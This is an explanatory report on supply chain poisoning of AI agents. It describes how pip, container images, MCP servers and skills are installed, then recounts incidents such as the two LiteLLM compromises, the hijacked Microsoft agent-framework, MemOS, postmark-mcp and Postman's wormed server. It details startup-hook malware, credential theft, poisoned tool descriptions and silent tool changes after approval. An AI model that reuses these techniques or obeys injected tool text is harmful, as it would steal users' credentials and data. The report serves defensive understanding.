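# Supply chain poisoning of AI agents through packages, MCP servers, container images and tool libraries

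## What an AI agent is built from and how the parts are installed

Supply chain poisoning attacks a computer system through parts that its builders took from someone else. The attacker puts malicious code or instructions into a component, and the victims install or load it themselves. Ordinary software faced such attacks long before AI agents, but agents make the problem worse because they run with their users' permissions and because a language model reads some of their components as text and may act on what it reads. A component here is any third-party part of an agent system: a code package, a server that offers tools, a container image, a downloadable folder of instructions or the model itself.

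### A model in a loop

For years the word "agent" had no agreed meaning. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025) defines a large language model (LLM) agent as one that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", which fits most current products. A longer definition in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) adds that an agent keeps state from one turn to the next and changes its environment through the tools it calls. A poisoned agent is dangerous because it can make such changes.

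An ordinary program runs the model in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the definitions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a shell command. If the model requests a tool call, the program carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns an answer with no tool call. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, which documents the development kit behind the coding agent Claude Code, describes the same cycle. In its example, a user asks the agent to fix failing tests, which takes four turns. The agent runs the tests in the first turn, reads two files in the second, edits one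 and reruns the tests in the third, and reports in the fourth.

The model only produces text, and the surrounding program opens files or sends messages based on it. That program runs under the account of whoever started it, so by default it can open that person's files, use their saved passwords and access tokens, and connect to the network. Developers can restrict this access. Anthropic's kit lets them approve named tools in advance, block others and require consent for the rest. When a rule blocks a call, the model receives the refusal in place of the tool's output, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not continue.

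Everything the loop handles, including file contents and command output, ends up in one prompt. Codex labels each item with a role that indicates how much weight it should have, with system messages first, followed by developer, user and assistant messages. These labels influence the model's behaviour but cannot guarantee it. This makes prompt injection possible, in which a model follows text from an outside source as if its user or operator had written it. The name recalls SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers learned to prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns against relying on the comparison because current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

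### Packages

Few developers write the loop themselves. Most install a framework, a package of ready-made code for building agents, usually from PyPI, the public registry for Python. A registry is a public service from which people download components. LangChain was the most downloaded framework counted in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026), with 126 million downloads a month as of May 2026. Such figures include every automated reinstallation, so they are a better measure of how often machines fetch the code than of how many people use it.

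A framework depends on other packages, which have dependencies of their own. A package installed only because another one needs it is a transitive dependency, and it can run code on the same machine as a package the developer chose by name. Python's standard installer, pip, works out the full set of packages to install. According to *Dependency Resolution*, a guide in pip's documentation, pip starts with the most recent version of the requested package, then takes the most recent version of each of its dependencies, and so on. If two choices are incompatible, pip backtracks and tries an older version of one of them.

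The developer's own list and the lists inside each package can restrict which versions can be installed. The requirement `==3.1` allows only that version, `>=3.1` allows it and everything later, and `~=3.1.2` allows 3.1.2 and later releases in the 3.1 series. A requirement with no version allows any release. All of these except the exact form allow releases that do not exist yet, so the same install command can fetch different code from one day to the next even if no one at the company has changed a line.

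While choosing which version of a package to install, pip may run code from versions it then rejects. Packages come either ready to install or as source, and pip's *More on Dependency Resolution* explains that pip must download and build a source package to learn what it depends on. Building generally runs the package's own build code.

The usual remedy for drifting versions is a lockfile, which records the exact version, and often the hash, of every package to be installed. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and it changes if even one byte of the file does. Later installs reuse the recorded versions, which keeps out malicious releases published after the lockfile was made but reinstalls any it already includes. Version ranges and transitive dependencies cause the same problem in npm, the JavaScript registry.

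### Container images

Many agents run inside containers. A container is an isolated process with its own file system, and an image is the packaged file system it starts from. Developers write the instructions for building an image in a text file called a Dockerfile. Its `FROM` line names an existing base image, and later lines add software on top. Docker's *Building best practices* describes the result as a snapshot that includes the base image, the libraries and whatever else went into the build. A developer who builds on someone else's base image therefore also ships everything in it.

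The contents of a container image never change after it is built. Publishers label images with tags such as `alpine:3.21` (Alpine is a small Linux distribution), and they can move a tag to a new image at any time. Docker's guide gives the example of a tag that points to version 3.21.1 today and to 3.21.4 three months later. Publishers do this on purpose, to deliver patches. A digest is a hash of an image's exact contents, so a Dockerfile that names the digest keeps getting the same base image even if the publisher moves the tag. Docker points out that a developer who does this also gives up automatic security fixes.

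The build cache also affects how often upstream changes reach an image. Docker reuses the stored result of an instruction if it detects no relevant change, so a line that installs packages may keep providing months-old versions. Docker's guide recommends rebuilding often, with options that bypass the cache and fetch a fresh base image, because old versions accumulate known flaws. However, a fresh build picks up the newest versions even if they have been compromised.

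### MCP servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to outside tools such as databases, calendars and mailboxes. An MCP server is a program that offers tools this way, and a client is the program that connects to it on the agent's behalf. The main development kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the release note for the protocol's current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

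Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) describes two standard ways for a client to reach a server. The client can launch the server as a subprocess on its own machine and exchange messages over standard input and output (stdio), or it can connect over HTTP to a server running elsewhere. The messages mean the same in both cases, but the risks differ. A local server is downloaded code running on the user's machine. Under Model Context Protocol's security guidance, clients should warn that the server runs with the client's own privileges, and a sandbox, meaning an environment with restricted access, is recommended. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex covers only its built-in shell tool, which leaves MCP servers to enforce their own limits. A remote server runs no code on the user's machine merely by answering, but it receives whatever the model passes to it, and its operator can change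 its behaviour without publishing a new version.

The client uses a server's tools mainly through two requests. It sends `tools/list` to find out which tools are available, and the server returns each tool's name, description and input schema. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of `get_weather`, which has a one-line description and a `location` field that takes a city name or zip code. To use a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments, and the server returns the result.

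The model uses the descriptions to select a tool. Shaikh and Montaruli found that frameworks copy the description into the model's context verbatim, and that the protocol sets no limit on its length or content. The descriptions of input fields and the results of calls enter the context the same way, so whoever writes the server writes part of the prompt. A server can also notify the client that it has new tools, and the client then requests the list again. A user who read every description at installation may therefore not have read the current ones. The standard recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but it leaves the interface to the client's developers.

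### Skills

A skill is a downloadable folder of instructions that teaches an agent a task. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file, `SKILL.md`, which contains a name and a description followed by free text. The folder may also hold executable scripts, reference documents and templates. Agents load these contents in stages to save space in the prompt. They load every skill's name and description at startup, using roughly 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or piece of a word). They load the rest of `SKILL.md` when they activate the skill, and the other files only when a task requires them.

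Installing a skill can be as simple as copying its folder into place, with no resolver or build step. The format has fields for a license and a description but none for a signature or a hash. An experimental field, `allowed-tools`, lets a skill's author list tools that may run without further approval, though support varies between agents. Where an agent supports the field, the author of a downloaded file sets the permissions under which that file's instructions run.

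### Publishing credentials and build pipelines

To poison an established component, an attacker needs a way to release a new version of it. A publishing credential, which is a token or account, lets its holder publish under the component's name. Registries generally accept a release from anyone with the right credential, so a thief's upload reaches users under the same trusted name as the maintainer's releases.

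Such tokens often sit in automated build pipelines. Each time a project's source code changes, the pipeline fetches the code, installs the dependencies, runs the tests, builds the package or image and, in many projects, publishes it. Docker recommends building and testing images this way. Pipelines therefore put third-party code and secrets on the same machine. A malicious package installed for a routine test may be able to read the token for publishing a different component, which the attacker can then poison too.

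### An example agent

A small company might use an agent to answer customer email. The agent runs in a container built on the official Python image, which the Dockerfile names by tag. The build then installs Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs, and a Python agent framework. The framework depends on litellm, a library that lets one program call models from many providers, so the build installs litellm even though nobody at the company named it. The framework doesn't require a specific version, and a pipeline rebuilds the image every night without a cache, so each morning the agent runs the newest litellm release that pip found compatible with the other packages.

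When the container starts, the agent launches an email MCP server with `npx`, a command that fetches a package from npm and runs it in one step. The launch command doesn't specify a version. An employee has also copied in one skill from a public registry, with instructions for wording replies to refund requests. The framework gives the model a shell tool and read access to a folder of customer orders. The container holds a key for the model provider and a token for the mailbox, and it has an open connection to the internet.

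| Part | What it can read | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model, hosted by a provider | The whole prompt, including customers' email | Request any tool call the framework allows |
| Python base image | Everything in the running container | Run code beneath all the other parts, including the Python interpreter itself |
| Framework, litellm and other Python packages | Both credentials, the order folder, every prompt and reply | Run any code under the agent's account, alter prompts and tool calls, send data out |
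| Email MCP server | The mailbox, and any file the agent's account can open | Read and send mail, run its own code, add text to the prompt |
| Skill | Nothing by itself | Steer the model, which has the shell and the mail tools; supply scripts for it to run |

The third row surprises people who think of a library as self-contained. Python does not isolate packages running in the same process from one another, so a date-formatting library could read the mailbox token as easily as the code that needs it.

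### Malicious or vulnerable, code or instructions

A malicious component was made or altered to do harm, while a vulnerable component has an unintended flaw that others can exploit. The MCP security guidance gives an example of each. An attacker may distribute a harmful program inside a server, or may use a web page to trick the browser into connecting to a legitimate but insecure server left running on the user's machine. If the example company finds that its litellm release was malicious, it has to assume that both credentials were stolen. If the release had a flaw, the company needs to update, and the damage depends on whether anyone exploited the flaw before then. CVE records, the numbered public entries for software vulnerabilities, mainly cover flaws.

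The two dangers also call for opposite approaches to updating. Installing every new release at once closes known holes quickly, but it is also the fastest way to receive a poisoned version. Pinning an image by digest guards against a poisoned update but, as Docker notes, means missing security fixes.

An attacker can plant a code payload or an instruction payload. The computer runs a code payload without involving the model, so a better-behaved model offers no protection. Such code hidden in litellm could copy the two credentials as soon as the agent starts, before any customer writes in. An instruction payload is text that does harm only if the model follows it. The model may follow it in some runs and not others, so researchers measure its effect as an attack success rate, the share of scored test runs in which the attack achieved its aim. A scanner built to recognise dangerous code may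 miss an instruction payload, because it is ordinary prose in a place where prose is expected.

Packages and images mostly carry code, while MCP servers and skills can carry code, instructions to the model, or a mixture, such as text that gets the model to run an accompanying script. Instructions can also reach the model without any component. For instance, any customer can try a prompt injection on the example agent by emailing it. But that email enters the prompt only when the agent reads it, whereas a tool's description is normally in the prompt from the start of every session.

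## Malicious code in Python packages

Malicious code in a package can run while pip builds the package from source, when a program imports it, or every time Python starts.

### Build, import and startup

Installing a wheel, the ready-to-install form of a package, runs none of the package's code, because pip only unpacks the files into the `site-packages` folder. A source package runs its own code when pip builds it. pip normally hides that code's output unless the build fails, so the developer sees only that the build started and succeeded. If pip builds a version just to learn its dependencies and then rejects it, that version will not appear in the list of installed packages.

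Code in a module does not run until a program imports the module. Python then executes the file from top to bottom, including any malicious lines. The developer sees an ordinary installation and a program that works as expected, perhaps with a short pause at startup or an unfamiliar address in the network logs. If the package was installed as a transitive dependency and nothing imports it, the code never runs.

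A startup hook lets a malicious package run its code without being imported. Each time Python starts, it reads the files in `site-packages` that end in `.pth`. These normally list extra folders to search for modules, but Python executes any line in them that begins with `import`. A malicious package that installs such a file gets its code run whenever anyone starts Python in that environment, whether for an unrelated script, a test or pip itself. Nothing on the screen connects this to the package. At most, a developer might wonder why a script that never goes online has opened a connection. Using `pip show` to check the package's installed version also starts Python, so it triggers the hook before it prints an answer.

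Uninstalling the package may not help either, since pip deletes only the files it installed, not those the malware wrote later. The security firm Island found a campaign of this kind on PyPI, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *DevGating PyPI Malware Hides Until it Reaches Developers*. Since 25 September 2026 the attackers had released eight packages, all working utilities, and had split the harmful code between pairs of them. The payload's encryption key was the name of a module that a real project would usually have loaded, so a scanner that imported the package on its own could not decrypt the payload and detected nothing. Once the code ran, it planted a startup hook that remained after the package was uninstalled. The campaign was small, with at most a few hundred downloads per package by mid-November. Its latest payload was a harmless placeholder, though an earlier wave had delivered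 a program for controlling the victim's machine remotely.

### LiteLLM, 24 March 2026

Most malware on PyPI comes in new packages, often with names that imitate popular ones. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an attack on LiteLLM, a package that people already installed 15 to 20 million times a week. The example agent uses this library, which can call models from many providers. LiteLLM also comes as a server called the AI Gateway, through which a whole company can send its model requests.

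Attackers poisoned Trivy, a security scanner used in LiteLLM's build pipeline, and through it obtained a token for publishing `litellm` on PyPI. Evidence in LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) suggests that they bypassed the project's release process and uploaded their own files directly to PyPI. They did not change the project's code.

The malicious versions went live on 24 March from 10:39 UTC. In version 1.82.7, the attackers put the payload in the gateway file `proxy_server.py`, so it ran when a program imported that file. Programs that used LiteLLM only as a library for calling models would not normally have done so. Version 1.82.8 carried the same payload and added a startup hook, `litellm_init.pth`, which ran it without any import. PyPI wrote in its summary that the malware "ran on install", but a hook in a wheel runs the next time Python starts, which in an automated pipeline may be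 seconds later.

The malware searched the machine for environment variables, SSH keys (used to log in to other computers), cloud credentials, database passwords and tokens for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines. It encrypted what it found and sent it to `models.litellm.cloud`, which had no connection to LiteLLM but looked enough like the company's address that a developer skimming a network log could easily have missed it.

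A bug exposed the malware, which could otherwise have stolen the same credentials without crashing anything. The hook in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, and it launched another Python process to do its work. Each new process ran the hook again, and the copies multiplied until the machine ran out of memory. An engineer at FutureSearch whose computer had seized up this way traced the problem to `litellm`, which a plugin for his code editor had installed as a dependency.

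Accounts differ on how long the versions stayed available. LiteLLM said about 40 minutes in its notice, but also warned everyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC. PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which stops further downloads. The first user report came after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and PyPI took another 1 hour and 12 minutes to act. It counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions. The 40-minute figure is hard to reconcile with that count, because at LiteLLM's usual rate of roughly 1,700 installs a minute, all users together would have downloaded only about 68,000 copies in that time.

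PyPI used the same rate to estimate what share of installs take the newest version. It would have expected about 260,000 installs over the whole window, so the malicious versions accounted for 40 to 50 per cent. The other installs presumably had a fixed version. LiteLLM's official Docker image was not affected because its build specified exact versions. The 119,000 downloads include automated reinstallations, so the number of victims was smaller.

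### Why attackers want a model router

A library that forwards requests to many model providers needs a key for each one. It handles every prompt and reply, and it often runs on a server that also holds cloud credentials and database passwords. A thief can use stolen model keys to run expensive models at the owner's expense.

LiteLLM can also be installed as a dependency of another package, without the machine's owner knowing. Its notice lists agent frameworks, MCP servers and orchestration tools among the packages that could have installed it. The example company's nightly build could have installed it this way. If the build ran at 4 a.m. in California, it would have started at 11:00 UTC, inside the window.

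Malicious code was in LiteLLM for only a few hours, and the data it stole surfaced months later. In August, Hudson Rock, a company that tracks stolen credentials, analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of the data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). These links do not show that anyone broke into the companies. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, wrote that the malicious releases may also have exposed credentials from hundreds of thousands of build pipelines.

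### Why the GitHub source looked clean

PyPI stores the files a publisher uploads, which need not match any code published elsewhere. The attackers uploaded their own files, so the payload never entered LiteLLM's GitHub repository. A developer who read the code there carefully that day would have found nothing wrong, and people who installed LiteLLM directly from GitHub were safe.

To find the payload, a reviewer had to download the package from PyPI, unpack it without installing it, and compare its files with the source. LiteLLM later did this for its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6, scanned them for known traces of the malware, and declared them clean. Such comparisons take some work, because a wheel may legitimately contain compiled or generated files that the source lacks.

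A package version with no matching release in its source repository can be a warning sign. In May 2026 an attacker uploaded three malicious versions of `durabletask`, a Microsoft package with over 400,000 downloads a month, to PyPI within 35 minutes. StepSecurity, a company that monitors build pipelines, found no tag, release or build run for any of them in Microsoft's GitHub repository. An automated check for a matching tag could have flagged these versions without analyzing their code, though it would have done little against the next attack on LiteLLM.

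### LiteLLM again, 21 October 2026

After March, LiteLLM adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which gives a project's build pipeline a short-lived token for each release, so the project keeps no long-lived token that could be stolen. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the company also signed its images and let only an account tied to one office laptop approve a release. On 21 October, an attacker published a malicious version, 1.107.0, through this hardened pipeline.

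The attacker got in through LiteLLM's internal platform for running coding agents. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) explains that an employee had accidentally put the platform's master key in a public repository in May. The company removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it. On 10 October the attacker used the key to take a GitHub token from the platform. The platform's agents used this token to propose code changes, and it belonged to an owner of the company's whole GitHub organisation. With it, the attacker ran build jobs that exposed more secrets, including two engineers' tokens.

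The attacker then tried to make the release process fetch its code from a different repository, `Berri-AI/litellm`, whose name differs from the genuine `BerriAI/litellm` by one hyphen. The attacker could not get the change approved, so they used the owner's token to switch off the protections and push it anyway. LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule that week to let two engineers ship bug fixes more often, so the attacker could start the release with one stolen identity and approve it with another. As Wang points out, an owner could have removed the rule altogether, but that would have left a more conspicuous trail. LiteLLM's first statements blamed the break-in on a recently patched vulnerability, and Wang's account replaced them two days later.

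A valid signature proves where a package came from, but the attacker controlled the real pipeline that built this one, so a signature check would have passed it. Comparing the package with its source still exposed the tampering. The Japanese company GMO Flatt Security found three files in the wheel that were not in the GitHub tag for 1.107.0, according to @IT's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026). Two were a `.pth` hook and its payload. The third was `sitecustomize.py`, which Python loads automatically at startup, so the malware had two independent ways to run.

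This code also guarded against the mistake that exposed the March version, using an environment variable to keep the malware from running twice at once. The malware collected the usual credentials and queried the databases of LiteLLM installations for the keys to model providers. It also checked a file on GitHub every hour for the address of further code to download and run, so the attacker could change what infected machines did after the package had left PyPI.

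The package was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, and the security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use, so victims who waited until the next morning to replace their keys were too late. This time LiteLLM told users to delete the malicious files from the command line before doing anything else, including running pip, because each Python start would run the malware again. In March its advice had included `pip show litellm`, which would have run the hook on a machine with version 1.82.8.

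### Microsoft's agent-framework, 17 November 2026

Agent Framework is Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building agents, and its Python package, `agent-framework`, has close to 200,000 downloads a month. On 17 November an attacker published version 1.26.1 of the package from the project's own PyPI account. PyPI quarantined it after 31 minutes. Two minutes later the attacker uploaded version 1.26.2, which stayed up for about eight minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026). The attacker could evidently still publish after PyPI blocked the first version. If a registry removes a malicious file without freezing the account, the attacker can upload another.

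Both versions used a startup hook. IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* describes the hook in 1.26.2 as a 23-byte file with a single import line, which loaded the malicious module beside it. The attacker also kept the dependency on Microsoft's real core package, so the framework worked normally while the malware ran in a separate background process. Between the two uploads, the attacker restored Microsoft's original package initializer, the file that runs on import, and moved the hook to a file named `af_runtime_diag.pth`. That name could pass for a diagnostic tool, and a reviewer who opened the second version's initializer would have found only Microsoft's code.

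The malware collected environment variables with names such as TOKEN or SECRET, credential files for Azure, Docker and other services, and the environments of up to 300 other running processes. It could therefore steal keys from any program on the same machine, even one that didn't use Python.

The malicious code also tried to obtain new credentials. A server in Microsoft's Azure cloud can request a short-lived access token from a service inside the cloud without a stored password, and a build job on GitHub or Azure DevOps can obtain a token that proves its identity in a similar way. Security teams favour these arrangements because they leave no long-lived secret on disk to steal, but the service responds to any code running on the machine. Version 1.26.1 requested tokens from Azure and Azure DevOps, and 1.26.2 added GitHub Actions. StepSecurity, quoted in Help Net Security's *Credential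 stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026), cautioned that the code only attempted these requests and that nobody had confirmed a successful one. The company also warned that replacing stored passwords does not cancel tokens already issued, so victims had to review what each machine's identity was allowed to do.

Probably few people installed either version. TechRadar estimated about 150 downloads by multiplying the package's average hourly downloads by the time the versions were available, but its own figures of 287 downloads an hour over 39 minutes give closer to 190. The estimate assumes a steady download rate and does not cover how many of the machines that downloaded the package held anything valuable.

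How the attacker obtained publishing rights remains unknown. Help Net Security noted that none of the security companies' reports explained it. Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026) reports that Microsoft told The Register it had made some repositories private while it investigated, but gives no cause. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, in *Китайски хакери удариха хранилище на Microsoft чрез AI агенти*, attributed to The Register the more specific claim that someone had broken into an administrator's account in Microsoft's GitHub organisation. This is weak evidence, because the report is second-hand and its opening conflates two unrelated incidents. At the end of November, Microsoft still could not say when it would reopen the framework's repository, according to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*.

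### MemOS and code inside the agent's loop

The compromise of MemOS in September 2026 exploited the software's role in an agent, whereas the malware in LiteLLM and agent-framework would have worked much the same in any other popular package. MemTensor's MemOS gives agents a memory that lasts between sessions. It comes as a Python package, `MemoryOS`, and as an npm plugin for OpenClaw, a program that runs AI agents. The plugin looks up relevant memories before the agent handles a prompt and stores new ones after a run.

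The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) reports that an attacker published three malicious versions of the plugin and one of the Python package, 2.0.34. All four launched sckit, a program that steals credentials. The Python package launched it on import. The plugin launched it when OpenClaw's gateway started and again each time the agent recalled a memory. On each recall, the plugin also passed sckit the user's prompt.

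A developer can cancel a stolen key, but nobody can take back a stolen prompt containing a customer's complaint or a passage from an unpublished contract. People also paste passwords into prompts, and SC Media advised users to treat any secret that had appeared in a prompt during that time as stolen. The other malware described here searches a machine's files and environment variables, which would miss a password typed only into a conversation. The plugin could also have changed the recalled memories before the model read them. The reported malware only stole data, but an attacker could have used the same position to insert instructions into the agent's context without publishing a poisoned tool description.

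Investigators gave slightly different accounts of how the attacker got in. SafeDep, a security company, found that the attacker had pushed commits to MemTensor's repositories that made the release pipelines leak their npm and PyPI publishing tokens. Another company, Socket, noted that the npm releases came from an account that had published legitimate versions before, but lacked the marks of the project's usual build process. It suspected a compromised account, though a stolen token would produce the same signs.

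The malware also contained templates for inserting itself into npm packages, Python packages and GitHub build workflows, so it could have used a token stolen from one developer to poison another developer's package. In its 23 September report, The Hacker News could not establish whether the malware had spread beyond MemTensor. By then, PyPI had quarantined the `MemoryOS` project, but the malicious npm versions were still available.

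## Malicious MCP servers

An MCP server is a program that someone else wrote. The protocol fixes the format of the messages the server exchanges with the agent, and the server's author decides everything else it does. Where the server runs largely determines how much harm a malicious author can do and whether anyone can check the code before using it.

### Servers on the user's machine

A local MCP server runs with the permissions of the person who started the agent, and it can do harm before the agent calls any of its tools. In November 2026 the security company Apiiro reported two servers on GitHub that posed as tools for the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. According to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026), a user had to copy one of them and point a coding agent at it. The malware then ran as soon as the agent launched the server,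 because the attacker had attached a hidden task to the server's main function. When Apiiro tested this on an isolated Windows machine, the server fetched an encrypted payload after about 18 seconds, before the agent had called a tool. Requiring approval for every tool call would therefore not have stopped it.

Part of the payload watched the clipboard and replaced any cryptocurrency address the user copied with one of the attackers' 23 addresses. Those addresses had received about $49,900 at mid-November prices, though Apiiro could not say how much came from victims. The attackers had also made their projects look popular. One of their repositories came up first in 18 of 54 searches a developer might plausibly run. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories Apiiro measured, 1,222 looked mass-produced. Users ran the code straight from GitHub, so scanners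 that check npm and PyPI releases never examined it.

GitHub stars are a poor indicator of a server's safety, even when they are genuine. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) scanned the source code of 14,353 servers from the official MCP registry for security weaknesses and found almost no correlation between a server's star count and the number of weaknesses flagged.

A user normally agrees to a local server once. *MCP-DPT* (2026) calls the usual arrangement "configure once, run always", meaning that clients relaunch every registered server at startup without further consent. In April 2026 OX Security, a company that sells software security tools, objected to how clients launch these servers. The client starts a local server by running a command from its configuration, and if that command starts something other than an MCP server, the client gets an error only after the command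 has run. Xakep's *В MCP нашли критическую уязвимость, но в Anthropic называю ее «ожидаемым поведением»* (2026) reports that OX asked Anthropic to change this in the protocol, and that Anthropic declined and called the behaviour expected. The change might have helped against attackers who can edit a configuration file, but it would do little about a malicious server, which starts correctly and answers the client like any other.

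### Servers on someone else's machine

Users cannot inspect the code running on a remote server, whereas a reviewer could download the poisoned LiteLLM release from PyPI and compare it with the source. *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026), by OX's research lead Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, points out that the code on the operator's machine can differ entirely from the code in the public repository. The operator can also replace it at any time.

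A server may also pass to a new operator when its domain expires. OX collected 15,465 server listings from public registries, with 5,095 distinct hostnames. About 2.3 per cent of the hostnames no longer led anywhere, and six belonged to expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. A buyer would receive requests from every agent still configured to use the old server, including any data the model put in them. Six is a small number, but servers go out of service quickly. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) followed a set of remote servers for twelve weeks, during which the share that worked fell from 72.7 to 52 per cent.

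### An impostor: postmark-mcp

Postmark, an email delivery service, offers an MCP server on GitHub that lets an agent send mail. In September 2025 a developer with no connection to the company copied its code and published it on npm under the same name, `postmark-mcp`. The early versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added a single line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled. The security company Koi discovered the change and called the package the first malicious MCP server seen in real use.

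Neither the model nor a careful user could have noticed the theft from inside the agent. The model asked the server to email a customer, and the server sent the email and reported success. If the user had to approve each message, they approved only the recipient and text the model had proposed, and the server added the hidden recipient afterwards. The theft was visible only in Postmark's email logs or in the package's code, which differed from the genuine version by that one line.

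This package had little time to earn trust before it turned malicious, although Koi wrote that such a tool can be legitimate for months first. The Hacker News dates its first upload to 15 September, two days before the poisoned release, and puts total downloads at 1,643, while Koi gave a rate of 1,500 a week. Koi guessed that a fifth of a week's downloads represented active organisations, each sending 10 to 50 emails a day, and arrived at 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails daily. That estimate is probably too high, because automated systems that copy or scan new npm releases add to the download count, and a package with more than a dozen versions in two days would have attracted many of them.

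When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm without replying. This stopped new installations, but the copies already installed went on forwarding mail. The example company from the opening section launches its email server with `npx` and no version number. If it had used `postmark-mcp`, a container started on 16 September would have run harmless code, while one started two days later with the same command and configuration would have copied every customer reply to a stranger.

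### A hijacked server: Postman

Checking the publisher's name would have exposed the false Postmark server, but not the malicious versions of Postman's MCP server, `@postman/postman-mcp-server`. Postman makes tools that developers use to test connections between programs, and its own account published three malicious versions of the server in November 2025.

Shai-Hulud 2.0, a worm that spread between npm packages by stealing publishing credentials, infected Postman's MCP server. Chehab's *Root Cause Analysis* gives Postman's account. On the afternoon of 23 November, Pacific time, the worm reached AsyncAPI packages that Postman's services depend on. Five hours later, an automated build at Postman ran for a repository without a proper lockfile, so it installed the newest, infected versions. The build had access to an npm token that could publish many of Postman's packages. For 17 of them, Postman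 had not turned on the setting that requires two-factor authentication and blocks tokens. Within fifteen minutes, the worm had published three infected versions of each. The MCP server was one of the 17, and the worm did not target it specifically.

Versions 2.4.10 to 2.4.12 of Postman's MCP server contained a worm. OSV's *Malicious code in @postman/postman-mcp-server (npm)* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, warns that the worm steals credentials and publishes them on GitHub, spreads to other packages the victim owns and may destroy the user's home directory. The app-security firm NowSecure (2025) learned on 26 November that infected Postman packages had compromised data from its build pipeline. It found no sign in its access logs that anyone had used the data, and its notice does not identify the package responsible.

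Postman revoked the token about three and a half hours after the worm used it. Chehab writes that the infected packages were available for about six hours, but in his timeline some were available for longer. Postman removed 13 after a little over five hours. npm's rules prevented Postman from removing the other four because public packages depended on them, and npm's staff took those down nearly eleven hours after publication. Chehab does not say which group included the MCP server.

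### A squatted name: mcp-server-postgres

npm lets an organisation reserve a prefix, called a scope, for its packages. Only Postman can publish under `@postman/`, for example. The official MCP server for the Postgres database also has a scoped name, but a developer may forget the prefix and type only the last part. In June 2026 someone registered the bare name `mcp-server-postgres`, so anyone who made that mistake with `npx` would download and run a stranger's package.

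OSV's *Malicious code in mcp-server-postgres (npm)* (2026) reports that the package's installation script sent the computer's name, the current folder and a few details about the operating system and npm to an outside address. npm runs the script during installation, so the data left before any MCP server could start. The package's author described it as a "canary" for research into package mix-ups, but Amazon's scanner still classed it as malicious because it collected data without consent. A second entry in the same record advises treating any machine that installed the package as fully compromised, which goes well beyond the behaviour Amazon described. The case is weak evidence of harm, but it shows how easily a thief could use the same method.

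Getting a malicious server listed in an MCP marketplace appears to be easy. OX submitted a harmless test server to 11 marketplaces, and Xakep reports that 9 accepted it.

### Malicious updates after approval

In what researchers call a rug pull, a provider wins approval for a harmless tool and then makes it malicious. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for tool definitions that clients can verify, gives the example of a wallpaper tool that a user installs and approves. Its developer later changes it to search the user's documents for financial files and upload them, but keeps the version number at 1.0. The client treats the tool as already approved and shows no new prompt.

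An attacker can deliver the change in a new package release. The security company Noma, cited in Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, warned that a server configured as `@latest` fetches the newest version each time the agent loads. A fixed version number prevents this, but it may not keep the server the same. In *ProbeID* (2026), reinstalling four npm servers at their recorded versions changed how three of their tools behaved. This may be because fixing a server's version does not fix the versions of its dependencies. A lockfile would fix those.

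A server can also change its tool definitions while the agent is connected to it. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) explains that the protocol does not require a client that receives a change notification to ask for the user's consent to the new definitions. A malicious server has no reason to send the notification, and some legitimate servers may fail to send it. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) describes server code that changes a tool without notifying the client. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, reports that current clients do not alert users when a definition changes.

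A client that compared every tool definition with the approved one would not have caught the change in `postmark-mcp`, because version 1.0.16 changed only the tool's behavior. Someone can compare the code of two releases of a local server, but outsiders can't do this for a remote one.

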